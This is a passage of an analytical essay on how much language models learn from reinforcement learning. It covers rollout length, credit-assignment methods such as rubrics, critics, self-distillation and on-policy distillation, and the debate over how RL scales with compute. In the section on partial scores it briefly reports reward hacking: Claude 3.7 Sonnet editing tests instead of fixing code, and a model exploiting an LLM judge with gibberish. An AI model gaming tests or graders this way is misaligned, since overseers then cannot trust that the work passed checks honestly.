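Recent evaluations fit this account. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the frontier horizon at 80% success on AISI's cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. METR (2026) likewise notes that, with high spending, new models can reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. But developers may have trained the newer models on longer rollouts, in which case little of this improvement is extrapolation. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know N for any of these models.

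Because of the waiting times, at least the longest runs probably involve extrapolation from shorter ones. A developer could fit several hundred updates on 14-hour rollouts into a few months, but only about two dozen on 19-day rollouts. A model that works for 19 days has almost certainly learned most of what it uses from shorter attempts. Agents can make that extrapolation easier by summarising their progress and continuing from the summary, so that each stretch of a long task resembles a shorter task.

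Tillman's definition allows a little direct practice, since up to 1% of training compute can go to tasks above the threshold. In a run with 5.3 million rollouts, like R1-Zero's, that 1% would be enough for about 530 rollouts, each 100 times as long as the average. These would provide at most 530 bits, but a few hundred bits can make a difference to a model that already has most of the necessary skills.

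### Experiments that train short and test long

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested RL on tasks in which a model inserts items into data structures. A model that practised single insertions got better at them but only marginally better at long chains of insertions, where one early mistake can corrupt everything that follows. A model that practised the long chains improved at both.

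Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar result in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*. Models trained and tested on four-step workflows completed all 20 test tasks. A model trained on four steps completed five of 20 tasks with eight steps and none with 16. Compounding errors are unlikely to explain the drop, since even a 90% success rate over four steps implies 81% over eight. Models trained on 16-step tasks completed between 17 and 20 of the 20 test tasks at that length, so the longer tasks were not too hard in themselves.

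*h1* (2025) comes closer to what a developer would want. It joins short problems into chains in which each depends on earlier answers, rewards only the final answer and lengthens the chains as the model improves. A model that solves each problem half the time would complete a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so training on full chains from the start would rarely produce a reward. If the model first practises shorter chains until it almost always completes nine problems, adding a tenth leaves the pass rate near 50%. *h1* proves that such a curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than training at full length throughout. The models also improved on other kinds of reasoning problem and on tests with long documents.

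Starting with short chains means a developer doesn't have to collect long tasks or waste rollouts on tasks the model has almost no chance of solving. But the later stages of training still use long chains, so *h1* doesn't show that a model can skip them. A chain of textbook problems may also be a poor substitute for a long project. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only given what the agent has already tried.

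These experiments used artificial tasks and, where the size is known, far smaller models than those in the evaluations. The agents in the evaluations could often run their code and see whether it worked, so they had a chance to fix mistakes before they affected later steps. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Tillman also expects higher ceilings in subjects where an agent can recognise partial progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Skill therefore probably transfers from short tasks to long ones fairly well in programming and much less well where feedback is slow or absent.

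### What transfer does to the cost

The argument about information per rollout is much weaker if a model can train on rollouts of 100,000 tokens and then work productively for 60 million tokens. The developer gets 600 times as many rewards per token as it would by training at full length, the gradient is less noisy, and an update takes minutes or hours instead of days. RL still provides far fewer bits per token than pre-training, but the gap no longer widens each time the model takes on longer tasks.

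Without transfer, the compute needed per reward rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens a task takes, and noise can make the compute needed for learning rise faster. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, which by AISI's fit means five to ten times as many tokens per task. Training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year. A developer that kept RL's share constant and trained on tasks at the frontier would therefore have compute for 15–57% fewer rollouts each year, if compute per token stayed the same. To avoid that, it would have to lengthen its training tasks more slowly than its models' horizons grow, or take compute from pre-training.

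## Ways of getting more learning from each rollout

Developers can also try to get more learning from each rollout. Plain GRPO reduces a whole rollout to one number and applies that number to every token. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, criticised this in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. RL then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts went well.

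The criticism is right about any single rollout. Averaging over many rollouts tends to cancel such errors, but long tasks need more rollouts because their gradients are noisier. A developer can use fewer rollouts by collecting more information about each one, or by assigning the reward more precisely to the steps that led to it.

### Partial scores and rubrics

A partial score gives credit for incomplete success, such as the share of tests a program passes. For tasks without an automatic check, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A language model grades the rollout against the rubric, and the points add up to the reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) expected rubrics to open many new subjects to RL. For example, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench.

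In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also judges its own rollouts on tasks that are hard to check, and RL improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this required only a small set of human annotations. Earlier, in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI combined automatic checks with a rubric that the model applied to its own work.

Even a detailed rubric doesn't solve Karpathy's problem, because GRPO combines the marks on, say, ten criteria into a single number and still gives every token the same advantage. The main benefit of a rubric is that it lets RL be used on tasks with no right answer to compare against.

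Graded scores also take work to design. Google's AlphaChip used RL to lay out circuits, with a reward that combined wire length, congestion and density. Engineers chose the relative weights only after extensive experiments. Dylan Patel and AJ report that the system shortened the wiring in one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%, but that figure doesn't show how much the graded reward contributed.

A model can also raise its score without doing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. Judges add further loopholes because they are large neural networks with their own weaknesses. Karpathy described a run in which the reward suddenly became perfect. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave them full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses.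 Karpathy guessed that RL against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

That guess now looks too pessimistic. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that modern RL relies heavily on language-model graders in subjects without automatic checks. Developers have evidently made these graders stay useful for longer, though they have to keep repairing them. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in its checkers throughout the project.

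### Rewards for intermediate steps

Process supervision scores each step of a rollout instead of only the result. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for K steps, the tokens in step k get credit for

rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K

If each step in a rollout is marked pass or fail, a wrong step lowers the total it is judged by and gets no credit for the good steps before it. With 100 marked steps, a rollout could provide up to 100 bits instead of one. For a million-token rollout, that would reduce pre-training's advantage per FLOP from about 4 million times to about 40,000 times.

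Step rewards help most when the model never solves the whole problem, as with the extremely hard mathematics problems that Fu and colleagues used. However, each step then has to be scored. A final answer can be checked against the known one, but a partial solution may have no reference. Karpathy said that many companies were trying to use judges to score the steps, which gives the model a chance to exploit the judge at every step.

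A step can also look useful without helping, as Yao and colleagues found when they rewarded agents for checking their work. A fixed reward for every useful-looking step encourages a model to add steps. Rewarding the change in estimated progress avoids this, because an agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it gains nothing overall. This method requires a reliable estimate of progress.

### Learned value functions

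A value function supplies such an estimate. Given the rollout so far, it predicts the chance of eventual success. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which DeepSeek derived GRPO, a second network called the critic makes this prediction. Training moves the critic's predictions towards the rewards that rollouts actually receive. In the simplest version, the advantage of a step is

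Aₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where Vₜ is the predicted chance of success before step t, and the actual reward takes the place of the prediction after the last step. If finding a bug raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, that step has an advantage of +0.3. If a careless edit then lowers it to 0.2, the edit has an advantage of −0.5.

These advantages add up over a rollout to the final reward minus the first prediction. The critic therefore uses patterns from earlier rollouts to divide the one reward among the steps, without adding new information about the current rollout. The critic also lets the trainer use each rollout as soon as it finishes, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in the group.

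If the critic is as large as the model, training it takes another 6N FLOP per token, which raises the total from 8N to 14N, a 75% increase. For the agent in *Divergent Paths*, which used about 54N per trained token, the increase would be 11%. The critic also takes up memory, which is one reason GRPO omits it.

A critic that predicts wrongly rewards the wrong steps. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, note that estimates based on learned predictions are usually less noisy than group comparisons, but biased. Good predictions are harder to make on long tasks because the critic, like the model, has only one outcome per rollout to learn from.

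It is unclear which companies find this trade-off worthwhile. Dylan Patel and AJ expected leading companies to keep using their own variants of PPO, partly because those companies have more compute than open-source developers. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind V4, and *Motif 3* (2026) used it for six of its seven specialist models.

### Branching from a shared prefix

A developer can also measure progress directly by having the model generate several continuations from a point partway through a rollout. The share that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step and 6 of 8 from just after it, the step appears to have raised the chance of success by 37.5 percentage points. Unlike a critic, this method collects new rewards and needs no second network.

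The estimates are noisy. With eight continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, the random error in the difference is about 25 percentage points, so even a gain of 37.5 points could be luck. Reducing the error to 10 points takes about 50 continuations on each side.

Branching also takes a lot of generation. A continuation from a random point covers half of a rollout on average, so eight continuations from each of ten points take as much generation as 40 full rollouts. Microsoft AI's software engineering rollouts had a median of 249 turns and 93 minutes, according to a chart in Lambert's talk. Branching eight ways at every turn of such a rollout would take about as much generation as 1,000 more full rollouts. A developer would have to pick a few important decisions to branch from. The developer could also train the model on the continuations.

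To branch an agent's rollout, the developer must restore files and running programs as well as text. DeepSeek's training platform can save a virtual machine and resume it within milliseconds, so restoring them is feasible at scale. But a continuation from early in a 14-hour task still takes almost another 14 hours, so branching is better suited to short rollouts with a few decisive choices than to the longest agent tasks.

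### Learning from written feedback

When a program fails, the computer often returns a message that explains why, such as a division by zero on line 73. Plain GRPO discards the message and uses only the reward of zero. Hübotter and colleagues developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the message to train the model.

The model first makes an attempt as usual. The trainer then shows the same model the question together with the error message and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that solution. This informed copy acts as the teacher. It writes nothing new, and only recalculates how likely each token of the original attempt would be now that the feedback is in view. The advantage of a token is

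Aₜ = log π(oₜ | q, f, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) − log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where f is the feedback. Tokens that look worse in hindsight get a negative advantage. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback asked it to leave out n. The informed copy disagreed mainly with the part of the code that set the end of the range. SDPO also calculates advantages for about 100 alternative tokens at each position, so it can make a better choice more likely even if the model didn't write it.

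Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems with a Qwen model of 8 billion weights. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. The informed copy needs one extra forward pass, which raises the FLOP per token from about 8N to 10N. Assuming equally long rollouts, SDPO needed about 31% of GRPO's FLOP to match its final score.

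The gain came partly from the content of the feedback and partly from assigning credit to individual tokens. Averaging the advantages into one number per rollout still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method did. Using both error messages and successful solutions as feedback gave 48.3% after 60 steps, compared with 39.9% for messages alone and 42.6% for solutions alone.

The programming result may show how quickly the model learned these problems more than how well it would solve new ones. The model seems to have trained on the same problems it was scored on, and a random half of the tests used for the final score also supplied feedback during training. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were separate, SDPO used only successful attempts as feedback and averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. Much of that lead came from one model's chemistry score, and GRPO scored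 higher in biology with both models tested.

SDPO can also learn before the first success, when GRPO has no signal. On very hard programming problems, where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a solution, SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

The method fails when the model can't use the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher can also drift as the model changes. Without a restraint on the teacher, the programming score peaked at 36.1%, compared with 50.6% with the best restraint.

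Long reasoning may be a more serious limit. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which one copy of the model acts as the teacher and is shown a solution. In tests with five Qwen and OLMo models, the method made reasoning models worse at long chains of reasoning. One possible reason is that a teacher that can see the answer has no need to explore or double-check, so it discourages these habits, which the model needs when it doesn't have the answer.

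Written feedback may also add little when the reward is already detailed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on writing fast GPU programs, where the reward measures speed. SDPO scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The test had only three runs, and the scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%.

The model can also write a new answer after reading a critique, as in *MulFeRL* (2026), but this takes another round of generation. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful answers that its informed copy had written. The fine-tuned model reached 42.7% on the programming problems and needed twice as much generation as SDPO.

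### On-policy distillation

If a better model already exists, it can score every token of the student's work. Ordinary distillation has the student copy texts that the teacher wrote. The student then never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make the same ones. On-policy distillation has the student write the rollout and the teacher grade it. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the advantage of a token is

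Aₜ = log π_teacher(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) − log π_student(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

When the student gives a token a 50% chance, the advantage is −2.3 if the teacher gives it 5% and +0.5 if the teacher gives it 80%. Negating the advantage and averaging it over the student's rollouts gives the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's choices are from the teacher's and moves towards zero during training.

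Having a teacher model score each token addresses Karpathy's complaint. In one example, the student was asked how many whole ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. The Qwen team used 17,920 GPU-hours of RL to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

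Thinking Machines Lab ran a more controlled comparison, in which RL produced the teacher. It trained a base model on mathematics with 70 steps of RL, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in under 10 steps. Distillation also worked with smaller batches and shorter rollouts, so in total it used 50–100 times less compute than RL. In another test, a student trained repeatedly on a single problem nearly matched the teacher.

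The teacher adds one forward pass, which takes 2N FLOP per token if the teacher is the same size as the student. If the teacher is four times as large, its pass takes as much compute as the student uses in total. This agrees with the nearly even split that Thinking Machines Lab reports for a 32-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student. The teacher can also grade an unfinished rollout, so training doesn't have to wait hours for an agent to complete its task.

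*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a researcher's notes on later work, describes the token-by-token score as surprisingly brittle over long rollouts. Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for only the token the student wrote gives a noisy estimate, which DeepSeek found often made training unstable. V4's training therefore compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a rollout of a million tokens, those probabilities would take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

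A teacher's suggestion may also be wrong for the student, for example if it starts a clever shortcut that the student can't finish. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that testing this directly would require the student to continue from each suggestion, as in branching, so it uses existing rollouts to reweight the suggestions instead. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that even a teacher with a higher benchmark score helps only if it reasons in a way compatible with the student's and has abilities that the student hasn't already met in training.

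### Comparing the methods

The figures for extra compute assume 8N FLOP per token for plain GRPO.

| Method | Signal per rollout | Extra compute | Stronger teacher needed? | Exposure to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | At most 1 bit | None | No | Loopholes in the check |
| Partial score or rubric | One score, perhaps 2 bits | Running the judge | No, but the judge must be competent | High with a model as judge |
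| Step rewards | One score per step | A check or judge for each step | No | Highest, since every step can be gamed |
| Value function | The final reward, divided among steps | About 75% with a critic of equal size | No | Loopholes in the final check; critic errors misplace credit |
| Branching | One success rate per branch point | About 40 rollouts for ten points and eight branches each | No | Loopholes in the final check |
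| Written feedback (SDPO) | A target at every token | About 25% | No, but the model must understand the feedback | Fairly low, but misleading feedback misdirects training |
| On-policy distillation | A target at every token | About 25% with a teacher of equal size | Yes, at least in the subject taught | Low, but the student copies the teacher's faults |

Although every token has a target, most tokens provide little useful information. The teacher's and student's predictions already match at most tokens, and many of the remaining differences are matters of style. The 50–100-fold saving that Thinking Machines Lab measured is therefore a better guide to the gain in learning than the thousands-fold increase in the number of scores.

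### What developers reported using in 2026

By late 2026, on-policy distillation had become a standard final stage of training. Developers train several specialists from a shared starting model, usually with a separate RL run for each subject, and then train one student to learn from all of them. The reports in the table describe this method. Lambert traces it to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and says that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models were also trained with it.

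| Report | Specialists | What the student compares with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2 | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | Probability of the token it wrote |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 10 | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |

DeepSeek replaced the stage that had mixed RL on different subjects, but it still trained every specialist with RL. Moonshot AI went further with *Kimi K3* (2026), a model of 2.8 trillion weights. According to Cognition, Moonshot trained an expert for every combination of subject and reasoning effort, then merged them. Cognition built SWE-2 on that model but trained all effort levels in a single RL run, and it still used a simple reward, pass or fail minus a penalty for cost.

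Merging can also slow training. When teachers share chips with the student, each training step has to wait while the system loads and runs the teachers (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid new rollouts by training the student on the rollouts and rewards that the specialists' training had already produced. This took about a seventh of the compute used to train the specialists, and was up to eight times as fast as generating new rollouts.

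Some specialist models can be merged without further training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged weights layer by layer from a few hundred of each specialist's answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. The method works when the specialists share a base model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) finds that merging gets harder when specialists have been through several kinds of training and drifted far from the student.

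### Who pays for the first discovery

Distillation needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as a search in which the model finds better strategies by luck and most of the compute goes into trying strategies out. The student can skip this search because it learns only the final strategy. If an RL run uses compute C and distillation uses a fiftieth as much, training one model with RL and distilling its ability into ten more uses 1.2C in total, compared with 11C for training all eleven with RL.

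Distillation can also spare a developer from repeating RL when later training weakens an ability that RL taught. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on internal company documents, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the earlier version raised the score back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

A merged model can be better overall than any of its teachers because it combines their strengths, but it needs another source of information to learn something none of them can do. Motif 3's developers switched off task rewards while merging, so at that stage the student could learn only from its teachers. Yue and colleagues kept task rewards and found that the rewards added to the gain from distillation. In SDPO, feedback from running the code allowed the student to become more accurate by the end of training than its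 original teacher had been.

In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) estimate that a problem with a 0.1% pass rate may need 10,000 or more rollouts for a stable gradient. To avoid this, they first fine-tuned their small model on several worked solutions to each hard problem. Many of these solutions came from a stronger model, a source that frontier models don't have. They then ran RL separately on groups of problems and merged the results by fine-tuning the starting model on the last 100 correct solutions to each problem. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 5.6% for GRPO without the extra solutions.

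RL budgets have kept growing even as learning has become more efficient. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and RL rise from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%.

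## How performance rises with RL compute

Counting bits gives an upper bound on how much RL can teach. Training curves show how much performance improves as RL compute grows, at least on the tasks developers measure.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that performance rises much more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. He expanded the argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* a month later.

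Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME problems against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right multiplies it by the same factor. OpenAI had removed the numbers from that scale. Ord estimated that each graph covered a hundredfold range of compute, and OpenAI later published a labelled version that confirmed this.

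Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. If raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, it would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold gives about the same gain as tripling inference compute.

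Ord checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, which shows accuracy on another version of AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. The figure of 10,000 is a round number, and the exact result depends on how one extends the lines. One method in the table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, and the other assumes that it multiplies the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by the same factor.

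| Chart | Accuracy with more RL | RL needed for 20% to 80%, using points | RL needed for 20% to 80%, using odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% with 100 times as much | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o3 | 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

All four results are within a factor of 2.5 of Ord's figure, so rounding matters little. The limited evidence for the RL slope is a bigger problem. It comes from two charts by one company, on one kind of test, and both charts include o1. The inference slope has broader support. Ord found about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. He notes, however, that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

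Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL compute. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. That would also fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but Ord inferred that ratio from the pattern it is supposed to confirm. He also suggests that no other leading company scales RL notably better, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but the companies could have used different amounts of RL compute to get similar results.

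### From two charts to a GPT generation

Ord next asked how much RL would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. No chart compares pre-training with RL directly, so he combined two conversions:

100 times the pre-training ≈ 1,000 times the inference compute ≈ 1,000,000 times the RL

He took the first conversion from estimates by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023. Both estimates predate o1, and Jones's is based on programs that play board games. The second conversion extends the half-slope from the o1 chart far beyond the range where anyone had measured it.

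Small changes in either conversion change the result a lot. If 100 times as much inference compute matched 100 times as much pre-training, the RL figure would fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000. If the RL slope were instead 55% of the inference slope, as the rounded readings of the o1 chart imply, the figure would fall to about 285,000. Ord calls his estimate an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the comparison between RL and inference.

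Ord estimated in late 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. By his own conversion, this produced an improvement about the size of a GPT generation for relatively little extra compute. Another millionfold increase from the level of Grok 4 would require a million times the total training compute. Ord compared this to replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five new data centres and running them on five years of the world's electricity. He expected 10 or 100 times as much RL compute to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains would require much larger increases in total training compute.

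### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply published in February 2026, agrees that extra inference compute is often the better choice for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it considers the evidence on RL thin, since the slopes come from a few points and outsiders don't know the training details. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used far less compute than OpenAI did, the best recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

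OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms and more varied tasks have since steepened the curve. This is plausible, but OpenAI has published no later curve to confirm it.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 a year. Epoch AI also makes this point, in reply to Ord's worry that longer reasoning would make AI permanently expensive to run because customers pay for it with every answer. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost a third as much in total, despite its higher price per token.

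At this rate, waiting six to eight months saves users as much as ten times more RL would under Ord's rule, although part of the saving comes from better training. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. The falling cost weakens Ord's conclusion about the burden on users but doesn't make the RL curve steeper.

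Ord's exchange rate also doesn't apply to tasks that the older model can't solve however many tokens it uses. RL can make such tasks possible, and Epoch AI gives many of METR's tasks as examples. The new model usually needs long outputs to complete them, so the user has to pay for inference after the developer has paid for RL.

A commenter on Ord's essay raised a more theoretical objection. Ord had connected the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each reward. But if RL needs k times as much compute as pre-training at every scale, and f describes how performance rises with the logarithm of pre-training compute, then for RL

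performance = f(log(C/k)) = f(log C − log k)

This constant multiple, k, shifts the curve sideways but leaves its slope unchanged, even if k is 10,000. The curve flattens only if the penalty grows with compute.

The commenter suggested that it might, partly because harder tasks need longer rollouts. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation and pointed to DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run, in which the average response grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or about one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if rollouts stayed the same length.

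The effect was slightly weaker for R1-Zero because its responses didn't start at zero length. By the figures above, going from 800 steps to 8,000 took about 51 times as many tokens, rather than 100 times. The longer responses also helped, since the model improved partly by thinking for longer.

Longer rollouts could therefore explain why RL might have half the slope of pre-training. Ord's millionfold estimate implies a third of the slope, so longer rollouts don't explain the whole gap unless the borrowed conversion is wrong. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, or 1,000–10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training. The guess rests partly on the idea that early RL runs repeated too small a set of tasks, because compute was then cheaper to increase than the supply of tasks. Developers can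 use more tasks and limit the length of rollouts.

### The ScaleRL experiments

Outsiders can't tell what else OpenAI changed as it increased RL compute. Khatri and colleagues controlled such changes in their own experiments, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They called the best recipe they found ScaleRL.

Most runs began with the same model of 8 billion weights and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems, with a limit of about 14,000 generated tokens. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 updates the model attempted each of them 16 times. They then fitted the average pass rate with this curve:

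R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose the model's pass rate starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 1, so the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. The table continues the example.

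| RL compute | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.24 | |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points in the middle of the curve and 3 near the top. With B equal to 1, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute. In ScaleRL's standard run, B was 1.92, so it would take only about ten times as much. The model would improve much faster than in the example but also reach its ceiling sooner.

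To test whether the curve could predict a longer run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on the 8-billion-weight model, then continued the run to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. However, the fitted curve rose only from 93% to 98% of its possible gain between those two points, so the test covered a nearly flat stretch. The test still ruled out some alternatives, such as a power law, which predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same early data. The S-curve predicted 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

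### What raises the ceiling

The table gives the fitted values for several of the larger runs. Three repeats of the standard run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

| Run | Compute to half of the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 GPU-hours | 0.610 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 2,818 GPU-hours | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 10,909 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
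| Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active weights | 4,242 GPU-hours | 0.710 |

Using a larger model raised the performance ceiling the most. Scout, the larger model, also passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. Larger batches and longer rollouts raised the ceiling too, but they slowed early progress, so a developer who compared the settings after 3,000 GPU-hours would have preferred the ones that later turned out worse.

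The run with longer rollouts is also a small test of how length affects learning. Its length limit was about 2.3 times as high, and it needed 4.4 times as much compute to reach half of its total gain. Compute therefore grew faster than length but slower than length squared, which was the pessimistic estimate from gradient noise. The comparison is rough because it uses one pair of runs, compares length limits rather than average lengths, and the run with longer rollouts had a larger total gain.

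The effects of other changes depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe similar to GRPO. The software that generated rollouts and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced this mismatch, which alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Switching to CISPO, which handles tokens from outdated rollouts differently, also raised it substantially. The original method stops training on a token once its probability has moved too far, whereas CISPO keeps training on it but caps its weight. Dropping problems that the model had solved at least 90% of the time also helped.

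After these improvements were combined, undoing any one of them in a 16,000 GPU-hour run changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. Most of the runs differed in speed instead. For instance, going back to the original treatment of outdated tokens lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Several of the improvements probably prevented the same kinds of instability, so one could make up for another's absence.

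Some choices, such as generating rollouts continuously, mainly affected speed from the beginning. How the advantages were scaled made little difference to either the ceiling or the speed. Varying the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32, with the total per update fixed, also made little difference to either.

A weak recipe can also fail before it reaches its ceiling. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts hit the length limit. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve does not describe these failures, in which more compute makes the model worse.

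These results support Epoch AI's doubts about treating the o1 slope as a general law, because different recipes gave different slopes and ceilings with the same base model and problems. Performance eventually levelled off with every stable recipe, which also supports Ord's expectation of diminishing returns.

### How model size changes the curve

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers a wider range of model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. They fitted the failure rate L, which is one minus the pass rate, with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

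log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

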